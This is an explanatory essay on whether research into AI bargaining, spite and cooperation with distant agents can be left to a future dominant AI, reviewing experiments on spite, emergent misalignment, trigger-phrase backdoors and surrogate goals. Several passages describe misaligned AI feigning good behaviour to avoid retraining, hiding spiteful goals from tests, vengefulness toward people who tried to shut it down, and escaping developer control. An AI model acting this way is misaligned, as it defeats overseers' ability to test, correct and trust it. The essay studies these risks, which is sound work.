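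The stepwise plan could fail if a developer finds a way to jump straight to a very capable system, or if competition tempts developers to take the faster route. People would then have to align that system mostly without help from AI. This failure is especially relevant to unipolar outcomes because one might expect sudden jumps in capability to make such outcomes more likely, as Clifton noted in 2020. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a jump, and that a jump leads to a single dominant power 80 per cent of the time, while gradual progress does so 30 per cent of the time. About 53 per cent of unipolar outcomes would then follow a jump.

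But a jump is not a separate reason to study bargaining early. An aligned AI produced by the jump can do the deferred research afterwards. If the AI is misaligned instead, the reason for early work is the alignment failure, and developers would have needed better training methods before the jump.

Research on the limits of cooperation is useful before anyone dominates, because people have to decide whether to encourage or resist the concentration of power. If it showed that several AIs would nearly always settle peacefully, there would be less reason to accept the dangers of a single ruler, while a joint project would look more attractive if they were likely to waste a third of their resources on conflict. People have to make that decision before any future AI could supply the answer. But the benefit mostly ends once one power has won, and it justifies a modest amount of theory more than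 a large research programme.

Some proponents of conflict research have accepted part of the argument for deferring it. They recommend putting less effort into questions that aligned assistants could answer later, and more into how overseers should use those assistants when bargaining problems arise.

### Commitments made too soon

An aligned AI could do damage by committing itself too early, before it had done the deferred research. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can force the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first. With these numbers, driving on is better only if the chance that the other driver will also drive on is below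 10 per cent. If both drivers wrongly put that chance below 10 per cent, they will crash.

A dominant AI has no such race to win on Earth. It might still be tempted to commit early, either to discourage extortionists or because of distant agents it will never meet.

An aligned AI would start a conflict that its overseers would reject on reflection only if two things went wrong. The AI would have to bargain badly or misunderstand what its overseers want, and consulting them would have to fail to prevent the conflict. If each failure had a 10 per cent chance and the two were independent, both would happen 1 per cent of the time. A dominant AI would also have time to consult its overseers.

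But the two failures could have the same cause. Overseers who know little about bargaining might teach the AI bad habits and then approve the bad decisions that follow. If the two failures always occurred together, the chance of both would be 10 per cent instead of 1, and having more time to consult would not help much.

Clifton therefore suggests giving overseers instructions on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an aligned AI. These instructions would succeed if the AI avoided catastrophic commitments early on and started from a position where further thought would improve its bargaining, even if the hard problems of bargaining remained unsolved. Clifton also suggests considering which kinds of this reasoning developers should prevent altogether at first.

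If one AI dominates, much of this work reduces to a single rule against making irrevocable commitments before the AI and its overseers have studied the question. The rule is easy to adopt, and anyone who worries about irreversible mistakes would already want it. Research on bargaining could still help overseers recognise a dangerous commitment, since a promise never to give in to threats can look like ordinary prudence.

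### Traits that could outlast a failure of alignment

If alignment fails, the best hope is that developers influenced the AI's dispositions before it learned to feign good behaviour. Once it behaves well only to keep its developers from changing it, rewarding good behaviour may no longer alter its goals.

Developers would not have to predict those goals exactly. Suppose they train two AI systems, each guarding a vault, and keep whichever scores higher. If both work honestly, the first scores 10 and the second 11, so the developers discard the first. If the first spends some of its effort sabotaging the second, it scores 8 and the second scores 5, so the developers keep the first. This selection rule rewards sabotage even though both scores fall, and the first system might come to value harming the other as an end in itself. If the developers instead rewarded each system only for its own score,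 the first would do better by working honestly, scoring 10 rather than 8. This change would remove the incentive for spite even if the developers had failed to make either system report truthfully.

Human evolution gives this idea some support. Someone who saw how early humans competed might not have predicted what they would come to care about, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to harm one another.

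Spite that an AI learns against one opponent might not extend to others. It is more likely to spread if the AI learns it in several settings, because a general policy of working out what others want and preventing it is simpler than a separate spiteful policy for each opponent. Conflict-prone preferences could also have sources other than competition between AIs in training. Clifton suggests that an AI could acquire them by learning from people's choices without correcting for biases that those people would not endorse.

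An early change to training helps only if its effects last. If later training replaces the goals a system develops early on, removing spite early may achieve nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists evidence about whether early effects last among the findings that would change the Center's view of the work. The Center did not think it was especially well placed to investigate this question, and expected alignment and machine-learning researchers to answer it. As an illustration, if early traits lasted in 30 per cent of the AIs that would otherwise end up spiteful, and better training removed spite from half of those, the work would prevent 15 per cent of the cases.

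### Whom a spiteful AI would harm

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (June 2024) defines spite as a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences. Vengefulness is spite towards agents that an AI believes have wronged or harmed it. A dominant AI could be spiteful towards anyone who survived its rise, and vengeful towards people who had tried to switch it off or retrain it.

To cause suffering on an astronomical scale, a spiteful AI would have to keep its victims alive or create new ones, rather than kill everyone quickly. Spite alone gives it no clear reason to create new victims, because wanting to frustrate existing preferences is different from wanting more preferences to frustrate. A sadistic AI, which values suffering itself, would have such a reason. A spiteful AI might also have one if its opponents had wanted above all to prevent suffering and it kept defying their wishes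 after they were dead. In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk described how AI systems could come to want to harm others in ways that cause vast losses of welfare as an important open question.

Some other preferences that can lead to conflict matter less without rivals. An unforgiving agent, as Clifton describes it, would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept a settlement it doesn't prefer. But a dominant AI can usually impose the settlement it wants. A taste for risk can make an AI more willing to gamble on a war that would bring it to power, but once it dominates, it has much less to gain by doing so.

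### Conflict research or ordinary alignment work

If a spiteful AI has no opponent, preventing its spite is more about preventing cruelty than conflict. The methods, such as changing how developers train a system and testing it for hidden traits, also come largely from alignment research. Conflict researchers mainly add the choice of traits to work on.

Taylor argues that full alignment would make this work less important. If the operator did not endorse a fully aligned system's spite, the system would probably try to remove the trait itself. An operator who did endorse the spite would be reluctant to use a method for suppressing it. The work is therefore most likely to make a difference for systems that would not otherwise be fully aligned. Taylor is fairly uncertain how far developers could influence such systems, but thinks they might have rough control over a trait like spite even if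 they cannot give an AI the right goals.

In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk knew of very little technical work elsewhere on preventing the kinds of misalignment that would lead to great suffering. Harmful traits in language models have since attracted much more attention, including from researchers with no special interest in conflict. Conflict research therefore deserves less of the credit for preventing such traits, although few of those researchers study sadism or spite specifically.

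Expertise in conflict is more clearly useful when a trait has both good and bad effects. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of punitiveness, which can help cooperation in some situations and cause conflict in others. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes looking for ways of punishing that deter others without encouraging vengefulness. A dominant AI has less need to deter others, so it would lose less if its developers suppressed its willingness to punish. But they would have to choose its training before they knew whether it would dominate.

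### Measuring spite and punishment

The measurement agenda was to define harmful traits, build tests for them, and find out which features of training or prompting produce them. Taylor stressed that tests for punitiveness must distinguish excessive punishment from desirable behaviour such as enforcing norms or deterring attacks.

One game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. Two players start with 100 points each and can give each other 50, which is doubled for the recipient. The model is told that it gave 50 points and its partner gave none. It can then spend 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. The game ends there, so a model trying only to maximize its own points would not spend them. A model that does might be enforcing a norm or taking revenge. If it also spent points to harm a generous partner, spite would be a better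 explanation.

*Outraged AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model punishes on someone else's behalf. One player divides 30 points with another, and the model can reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points. When enforcing fairness, models gave emotion priority over the points they would lose. An AI with this trait might punish even at a large loss to itself. But the models' reports of their emotions don't show that they feel anything, and punishing unfairness is very different from wanting to harm the innocent.

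*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports behaviour that looks more like spite. Players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, see what the others contributed, and can then pay to punish them. The option to punish slightly reduced contributions instead of sustaining them, and players who contributed more received more punishment. For each extra unit that a player contributed, the punishment it received rose by 0.62 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 in one with 7 billion and 0.41 in one with 14 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and a rough measure of its size.)

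The researchers tried four names for the same penalty, including "fee" and "deduction", and concluded that the cost of the penalty, more than the word "punishment", explained the lower contributions. But the models are small and may have misunderstood the game. The effect was weaker in the larger models, as one would expect if confusion caused it, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also had to use a program to turn the models' written answers into numbers.

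*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) provides better evidence against complete deferral. It tested 25 leading models from seven developers on 38 games. The models became alike in how rationally they competed but differed in how they cooperated, across both developers and generations. Greater ability therefore does not seem to produce a single way of cooperating. Developers' choices may explain some of the differences, and if so, other choices could change them.

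*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and training objectives left many of the preferences unexplained. The preferences were for things like avoiding tedious work, so the experiment shows nothing directly about spite. If spite followed the same pattern, it would be stronger and more coherent in a more capable AI, and the AI's developers might not have expected it.

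### How little training it takes

The measurement agenda listed several experiments then under way. In one, Maxime Riché trained models to behave spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, to see whether they would also do so elsewhere. In another, Julian Stastny worked with models that misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. His example was a model that responds to the trigger with a hateful message in either capitals or lowercase. The question was whether training the model to use lowercase on ordinary prompts would also stop it from using capitals in the hateful message. If it did, developers might be able to soften a misaligned AI's worst behaviour without finding its trigger or removing the misalignment.

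Taylor thought it fairly likely that the Center on Long-Term Risk would change direction within a few years, and it soon did. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center said it would spend most of its research effort on language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, one theme of the persona research that followed was emergent misalignment. Taylor became research director in January 2025 and left in August.

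Emergent misalignment occurs when a model that learns to behave badly at one narrow task also behaves badly at unrelated ones. In the best-known experiments, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on other subjects. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that there were very few fine-tuning examples compared with the original training data, and that they contained only code. Nothing in them suggested that AI should enslave humans or that Hitler would make a good dinner guest, yet the models expressed both ideas.

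Later experiments produced similar surprises from training data that looked harmless. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes researchers who trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the bad Terminator's goals. The researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such effects. Other researchers have given leading models narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian personas with very little fine-tuning.

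Developers may be able to limit the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on inoculation prompting, in which training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Anthropic found at about the same time that similar methods helped prevent emergent misalignment.

These experiments make it more plausible that an AI could become spiteful as a side effect of training for something else. They also raise doubts about whether the effects of preventing spite early would last. If a small amount of further training can make a well-behaved model malicious, later training might also undo a good disposition that developers instilled at the start.

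It is also unclear how common such accidents would be. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, an expert said standard commercial models pose a low risk to the public, since the most striking results came from models that researchers had fine-tuned under specific conditions. Organisations that fine-tune models themselves face a higher risk. According to Nature Asia, researchers still need to find out why the effect occurs and how to prevent it.

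### A test of surrogate goals

The measurement agenda also listed the experiment in which language models faced threats to burn money. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran it on 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory, and threatens either to spend a sum of money spreading damaging rumours or to burn the same sum. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in.

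The researchers first had to adjust the instructions to get behaviour worth measuring. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to serious ones.

The simplest of the four methods described surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one. Another fine-tuned the model on suitable responses. The remaining two used three separate requests to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and decide how to respond. One of these also fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting. Fine-tuning the whole response matched the original behaviour slightly better than the three-step methods. The comparison is less reliable for GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable answers in only 55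 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should not make the model rush to save banknotes when nobody is making a threat. The researchers tested this on 1,216 further scenarios. The three-step methods changed the model's choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Simple instructions changed them by a little over 5 points if the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10 if it could not.

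These results are useful for bargaining among several AIs, but they don't show that surrogate goals would work in practice. In the tests, the models could only give in or refuse, each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent, and nobody had to convince an extortionist that the model cared about burnt money. The tests also used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old.

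The three-step methods are also limited because the model that makes the final decision sees only the rewritten threat. This is partly because Oesterheld and colleagues feared that the model would be less willing to give in if it knew that the real threat could not harm anyone. A far more capable AI might well realise that anyway, but an aligned one could still understand why a surrogate goal is useful and choose to act on it. If one aligned AI dominates, work on surrogate goals is therefore among the easiest parts of conflict research to defer. The AI could adopt a surrogate goal when an extortionist appeared, and would probably be better than today's researchers at making it credible.

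### From language models to a dominant AI

None of these experiments gives a model the power to do enormous harm when nobody can stop it. Taylor concedes that researchers cannot yet, and may never be able to, simulate such situations realistically enough to check whether their tests predict what an AI would do. The best substitute is to see whether a test that predicts behaviour in one setting also does so in others. Taylor is more confident that the work would give researchers useful skills than that its results would apply directly to advanced AI.

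A capable AI may also recognise a test. If it is spiteful and expects its developers to retrain it for showing spite, it has a reason to answer as a harmless AI would. Good results would then be least informative about a misaligned AI that is hiding its goals, which is the case where preventing spite matters most. Spiteful behaviour in a test would be more informative, provided the developers could rule out confusion.

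Researchers can still test whether early traits last. They could make several small models spiteful early in training, continue with ordinary training, and measure how much spite remains. They could then repeat the experiment with larger models. If the spite disappeared every time, developers would have less reason to intervene early. If it lasted longer in more capable models, they would have a strong reason to avoid training that rewards spite. Developers would need the answer before they trained an AI that could escape their control, so they could not leave this question to a dominant AI.

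## Alien civilisations and agents beyond causal contact

An AI that had disarmed everyone on Earth could still meet a civilisation from another galaxy, split into separate powers as it spread through space, or take account of agents it will never meet. These scenarios require several powers somewhere, though not several comparable powers on Earth, so a sceptic could say that proponents have only moved the multipolar premise from one planet to the whole universe.

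The larger premise does rest on separate evidence. How common aliens are is a question for astronomy and biology, so someone who is sure that one AI will dominate Earth can still expect it to meet others in space. For the same reason, though, aliens would matter about as much if several powers shared the Earth, so they would add to the research's value in every outcome rather than specifically protect its value if one power dominates. Suppose that preparing for distant agents is worth *x* in either outcome, and that the earlier figure of 10 for multipolar outcomes left it out. At a 70 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome, and with no other unipolar uses, the research is worth 3 + *x*, which beats an alternative worth 4 only if *x* is above 1.

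### When another civilisation might arrive

Many recent estimates of contact build on the model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021). The model describes "grabby" civilisations, which all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep civilisations like ours from arising there. A grabby civilisation stops expanding only where it meets another one.

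The model needs three numbers. One is the number of hard steps between dead matter and a grabby civilisation. A hard step is a change that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce such a civilisation.

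By this formula, humanity is surprisingly early. Small stars last much longer than the sun, so most advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. Over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by a deadline for new civilisations to appear. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that finds it still empty must have arrived early.

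Hanson and colleagues estimate the second number, how often grabby civilisations arise, by treating humanity's date as typical for a civilisation that might become one. The third number is the speed of expansion. Slow expansion would leave large, visibly altered regions in our sky, and astronomers see none. If the aliens travel at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their territory, so few observers see that territory before they arrive. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that they travel very fast. On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our civilisation would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

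The empty sky is weaker evidence if aliens can expand inconspicuously. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of visible galaxy-wide civilisations doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines. If expansion is quiet, Hanson and colleagues expect it to be slower, with faint borders that astronomers could look for.

Aliens play an even larger role in a 2019 simulation, which assumes that probes from Earth travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. On average, other civilisations have already claimed 95 per cent of the space the probes could ever reach by the time the probes arrive. If nobody from Earth ever left, other civilisations would eventually take 64 per cent of the rest, leaving less than 2 per cent of the reachable universe empty.

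This result depends on how much we should infer from our own existence. The simulation uses the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If two hypotheses are otherwise equally likely, but one implies 1,000 civilisations like ours and the other implies 10, the assumption makes the first a hundred times as likely. Without this assumption, it is quite plausible that life is so rare that an AI from Earth would never meet another civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is more likely than not that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) compares several ways of making this inference.

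Someone who rejects the self-indication assumption may still have to act as if it were true. Suppose you believe that your choice also settles what all your exact copies elsewhere will choose. Your choice then matters a hundred times as much in a universe with a hundred times as many copies, so you should act mainly on the hypothesis that civilisations are common. But this argument relies on the same disputed kind of decision theory as the case for acausal cooperation, so a funder who doubts that theory should give less weight to both.

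In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché (2025) considers what these estimates might mean for priorities. His first hypothesis is that other civilisations will claim most of the resources within our reach whether or not humanity expands. The second is that they would do about as much good with each unit of resources as we would. If both are true, whether a civilisation from Earth spreads into space matters less, and how it behaves there matters more. The second hypothesis is much harder to test, because we have only one example of a technological species.

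One of Riché's suggestions is to give early AI systems an active desire not to colonise space, which developers could remove once the systems reliably accepted correction. A misaligned AI with this desire would be unlikely to start a war with aliens, even if nobody had taught it to bargain.

### What an AI could not fix in 200 million years

Contact between civilisations need not lead to war. Hanson and colleagues assume that civilisations stop expanding where they meet, and nobody knows whether attack or defence would be easier over such large distances. A civilisation might attack its neighbours because it feared they would attack first. But if a defender could destroy everything of value in a region before losing it, an attacker would gain nothing. Neighbours might also trade. If one of them experimented on minds without caring whether they suffered, the other could offer it something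 in return for using some equivalent of anaesthetic.

The case for leaving such problems to the AI itself is strongest here. A dominant AI would probably have hundreds of millions of years before it met anyone, and it could study bargaining before it launched its first probe. The expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach while it waited, but a civilisation that arose 10 billion years from now could still reach about 15 per cent of the volume that we can. If the loss is roughly even over time, a delay of a million years would reduce the reachable volume by less than 0.01 per cent. Aliens could claim a little more space in the meantime, but a million years is only half a per cent of the shortest wait before meeting them in Hanson and colleagues' range.

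Work done today would therefore have to prevent a flaw that the AI would never correct, such as spite. The possibility of aliens strengthens the case for preventing spite, because a spiteful AI could harm them, perhaps in very large numbers. It adds little to the case for studying treaties or surrogate goals.

Spite would also have to last until the AI met aliens. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of losing the trait every million years, the probability that it was still spiteful would be about 13 per cent after 200 million years and about two in a billion after 2 billion years. An AI that deliberately protected its goals from change could be far more likely to stay spiteful. Preventing spite today can affect an encounter with aliens only if this kind of lock-in is possible.

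### One power becoming many

A dominant AI might face other powers in space even if there were no aliens, because it could not supervise distant colonies. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. If a colony there changed its plans, the response from the AI on Earth would arrive about five million years later. Each colony would have to make its own decisions, and some could become as powerful as the AI that founded them.

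Whether colonies with the same goals have reason to fight depends on whether those goals refer to the colony itself. Two AIs that both want the universe to contain as many happy people as possible have no reason to fight over a star, because either would use it in the same way. But if each AI wants to control as many stars as possible, their interests are directly opposed even though their characters are identical. An AI that values its own power or reward could therefore end up at war with its copies.

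The colonies' goals could also drift apart. If each of 1,000 colonies had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious change in its goals, the chance that at least one would change would be about 63 per cent. The other colonies might not know which one had changed, because their information would be years or millennia old. A loyal colony might then attack another loyal colony that it wrongly suspected. But the colonies would know one another's original design, which might make inspections and promises more credible than they would be between strangers.

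The founding AI could try to prevent all this before it expanded. It could send identical systems to every star, protect them against copying errors, and broadcast updates from a single centre, though a corrupted update would reach every colony. It could limit each colony's resources and keep a stronger force to police the limit, but that force's goals might change. Or it could harvest distant stars with simple machines that made no plans of their own. The AI would be better placed than we are to choose between these options.

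Most work on break-up can wait, but researchers could already test whether current AI systems treat what happens to their copies as if it had happened to themselves. If developers found that some kinds of training produce more self-regarding goals than others, they could use that knowledge while they still controlled the training.

### Cooperation without contact

The last use concerns agents so far away that no signal will ever pass between them and Earth. Imagine that the dominant AI has a near-copy, a twin, in such a place. The twins reason alike but want different things. Each can use some spare resources for its own goals or help the other by producing something the other wants to exist, wherever it is. Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

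| | Twin helps | Twin doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **AI helps** | 3 each | AI 0, twin 5 |
| **AI doesn't help** | AI 5, twin 0 | 1 each |

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. The AI can't affect the twin's choice, so it treats the chance that the twin helps as a fixed number, *q*. Helping is worth 3*q* to the AI. Not helping is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1, which is larger whatever *q* is. So the AI doesn't help, the twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

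Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Because the twins think alike, the AI's choice is evidence about its twin's. Suppose they make the same choice 90 per cent of the time. If the AI helps, it can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it doesn't, it can expect 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. So it should help, and two evidential reasoners will probably get 3 each. With these payoffs, helping is better whenever the twins match more than about 71 per cent of the time.

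Few agents will be that similar, but in a large universe there may be very many of them. Oesterheld explains the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, whether to take $5 for themselves or give $2 to every other player. If everyone takes the money, each gets $5, and if everyone gives, each gets $38. Taking is always better by causal reasoning, but giving is better by evidential reasoning if a player's choice to give is evidence that each of the other nineteen is more than about 13 percentage points likelier to give. With a thousand players, a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

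Oesterheld applies this reasoning to agents with different values across the universe. Someone who cares only about suffering may live in a world where little of it is left. They could reduce it slightly further, or use the same resources to build a happy society full of art and science, which many distant agents would value far more. Somewhere else, an art lover may live among great art and terrible suffering. If each does what the other would want, both gain. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should pursue one shared compromise between their values. They must care about what happens in places they will never see, but they don't have to return favours directly.

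An AI that dominated Earth would be especially well placed to take part in the compromise, since it could devote a whole region of space to it without worrying that a rival would exploit this generosity.

### Objections to cooperating at a distance

Many philosophers prefer causal decision theory to evidential decision theory. In a standard objection to the evidential theory, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. Defenders of the theory reply that a person who feels the desire already has this evidence, and smoking adds none.

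Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential cooperation in large worlds: potential objections*, collect arguments for and against causal decision theory and think that nobody should be very confident in it. In one example, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, an agent must take one of two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 pays 10 if P is true and loses 1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays 1 if P is true and loses 10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by 9 either way, so causal decision theory recommends it. But anyone who takes Bet 1 should be confident that P is false, and anyone who takes Bet 2 should be confident that it is true. People who take Bet 1 can therefore expect to lose 1, while those who take Bet 2 can expect to win 1.

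Even someone who accepts evidential reasoning may doubt that we are similar enough to agents with different values for cooperation to benefit us. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If you give something up for others, that is evidence that agents with your values elsewhere are doing the same, which is a loss by your values. You gain only if agents with different values also become more generous.

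Suppose that both groups are equally large, and that your choice is a tenth as much evidence about agents with different values as about agents who share yours. A gift is then worth making only if the recipients gain more than ten times what you lose. If your choice is a thousandth as much evidence, they must gain more than a thousand times what you lose. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, guesses that the fraction is at least a tenth for other humans, though he is quite uncertain. He expects our choices to be weaker evidence about aliens, and weaker still about misaligned AIs, whose minds and situations probably differ more from ours.

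A dominant AI might be more similar to distant AIs than we are. But then the AI's choice, rather than ours, would be the evidence about what they choose, and the AI can make that choice itself.

Distant agents must also agree, without talking, on what counts as cooperating. One may be able to give away a galaxy, while another can only refrain from some harmful project. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem and suggests that agents might independently settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a well-known formula for dividing gains. In several of the paper's simple examples, the gains shrink as the agents become less sure that the others exist. Nguyen and Aldred hope that agents can avoid comparing particular options by committing to a general rule of doing their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. They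 acknowledge unpublished work that considers the problem severe enough to make the whole idea irrelevant.

### Threats from agents nobody will meet

An AI that cooperates with distant agents might also be vulnerable to extortion by them. In an acausal threat, a distant agent works out how the AI would respond if it expected something terrible to happen in the agent's region, such as the creation of vast numbers of suffering minds. If the agent predicts that the AI would give in, it commits to the threat. The AI works out what such agents would do and changes its behaviour to suit them, without any communication between them.

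The AI's simplest defence against threats from distant agents is to ignore them. In Clifton's threat game, the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it refuses, so a threat is worthwhile only if the probability of giving in is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A distant agent that correctly predicts a refusal therefore has no reason to make the threat. Distant agents are also easier to ignore than an extortionist on Earth, who can send a demand. The AI would face no threat from a distant agent until it had thought about that agent in considerable detail, which it could decline to do.

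Ignoring threats is not completely safe. A distant agent may wrongly predict how the AI will respond, may have committed itself to the threat before making any prediction, or may be spiteful and enjoy carrying it out. An AI that refused to think about distant agents at all would also give up any gains from cooperating with them. But the AI would have very little evidence to justify giving in, because it would never find out whether the agent existed or had carried out its threat.

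Evidential reasoning might discourage some threats, because an agent that makes them gets evidence that similar agents are threatening it. In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about norms among agents beyond causal contact, a reader suggests that anyone who tries to exploit the norms automatically drops out of the group that others cooperate with. Neither effect would deter an agent whose reasoning was unrelated to that of other agents.

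### The cosmic host

In a draft manuscript, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers what we might owe to powers beyond Earth. He suggests that a "cosmic host" of such powers may have preferences or agreements that amount to norms for everyone, including newcomers. If so, we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that follows those norms and contributes to the wider community. Caring only about humans and other creatures on Earth might be objectionable in the way individual selfishness is.

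In this picture, the AI that dominates Earth is junior to the cosmic host. It would have much to lose by offending the host, so humility might serve it better than skill at making threats. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what a superintelligence would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether advanced minds come to think alike.

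The last assumption complicates the case for funding preparations. If advanced minds do come to think alike, a capable AI should discover the host's norms without our help, and if they don't, there may be no common norms to discover. Present work would matter mainly if the AI could discover the norms but didn't want to follow them, which is again a question about its dispositions.

### What an agent cannot undo

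Finnveden would leave most questions about distant agents to the future, when people or AI systems will know more about what other civilisations value. But he warns that making an unwise commitment or learning too much too early could be irreversible.

The second is less familiar, since we usually expect knowledge to help. In the twin example, the AI could run a perfect simulation before choosing and learn what its twin chose. If the twin has helped, the AI gets 3 by helping and 5 by not helping. If the twin hasn't helped, the AI gets 0 by helping and 1 by not helping. Either way, it now does better by not helping, because its own choice is no longer evidence about the twin's. It also can't easily unlearn the result. The twin thinks alike, so it runs the same simulation and reaches the same conclusion. Each gets 1, whereas each could have expected 2.7 by helping without running the simulation.

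The AI could protect itself by committing in advance to act as it would have chosen before it learned anything. Some decision theorists recommend this policy, which they call updatelessness. But early commitment is the other mistake on Finnveden's list, and an AI that made the wrong commitment might bind itself to honour a bad bargain or carry out a threat. Both waiting and committing are risky, so it isn't obvious which a cautious developer should prefer. Finnveden suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent. This would be easier than solving decision theory, and it would leave both options open.

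Nguyen and Aldred want powerful AI systems to cooperate with distant agents. They see three ways we could lose that chance: the AI may be misaligned, its overseers may not want it to consider the idea, or it may share our values but reason badly about a subject so far from its training. Work now would make the most difference if advanced agents don't all reach the same view of decision theory. They also warn that this work could detract from work on alignment.

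A commenter replied that decision theory has too many open problems for people to choose a theory for an AI in time, and that it would be better to build an AI that is good at philosophy and let it settle the question before it makes any major decisions. Nguyen agreed with much of this and said that a lack of exciting proposals was one reason for not working on the subject full-time. The commenter's plan requires an AI that cares about getting the answer right, so it doesn't help if alignment fails.

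For that case, Finnveden considers how to make a misaligned AI treat alien civilisations better, for example by making it more inclined to look for deals that benefit everyone. He estimates that evidential cooperation could make such work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. The multiplier matters only if the original value isn't tiny. On the earlier scale, where the best alternative was worth 4, work worth 0.05 would rise to between 0.075 and 0.5, and work worth 0.5 to between 0.75 and 5.

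### How language models reason about these choices

Developers can already check whether an AI leans towards evidential or causal reasoning. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like the twins' dilemma. Some have an answer that all decision theorists accept, and so test how well a model understands the subject. Experts disagree on others, so a model's answers show which theory it favours. Attitudes differed considerably between models from different companies, but each model was fairly consistent across kinds of question. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions also tended to favour evidential decision theory.

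If that tendency continues, a dominant AI might come to favour cooperation with distant agents without being trained to, which would leave less for Nguyen and Aldred's proposal to achieve. It might also begin to reason about distant agents and their threats before its developers had decided whether it should. But the 2024 results show a correlation among models that are now old, and a model that endorses a theory in writing may not act on it.

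Evidence about newer models is less direct. The 2026 comparison of 25 leading models found differences in cooperation, but these don't reveal which decision theory each model uses, because a model can cooperate by imitating polite people or because it expects a reward. A better test would keep the payoffs the same but tell a model that its partner is an exact copy in one round and an unrelated program in the next. An evidential reasoner should cooperate more with the copy, while a causal reasoner playing only once should treat both alike.

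## Weighing the cost against small chances of very large benefits

An AI's dealings with aliens or distant agents might matter enormously, but research today probably has only a tiny chance of changing them. A funder has to weigh that chance against modest costs that are much better known.

### What the research costs

The Center on Long-Term Risk's spending rose from £1.72 million in 2022 to £2.36 million in 2024, while its income fell from £3.38 million to £2.31 million, according to *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which makes grants and runs events, spent £1.73 million in 2024, according to the Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

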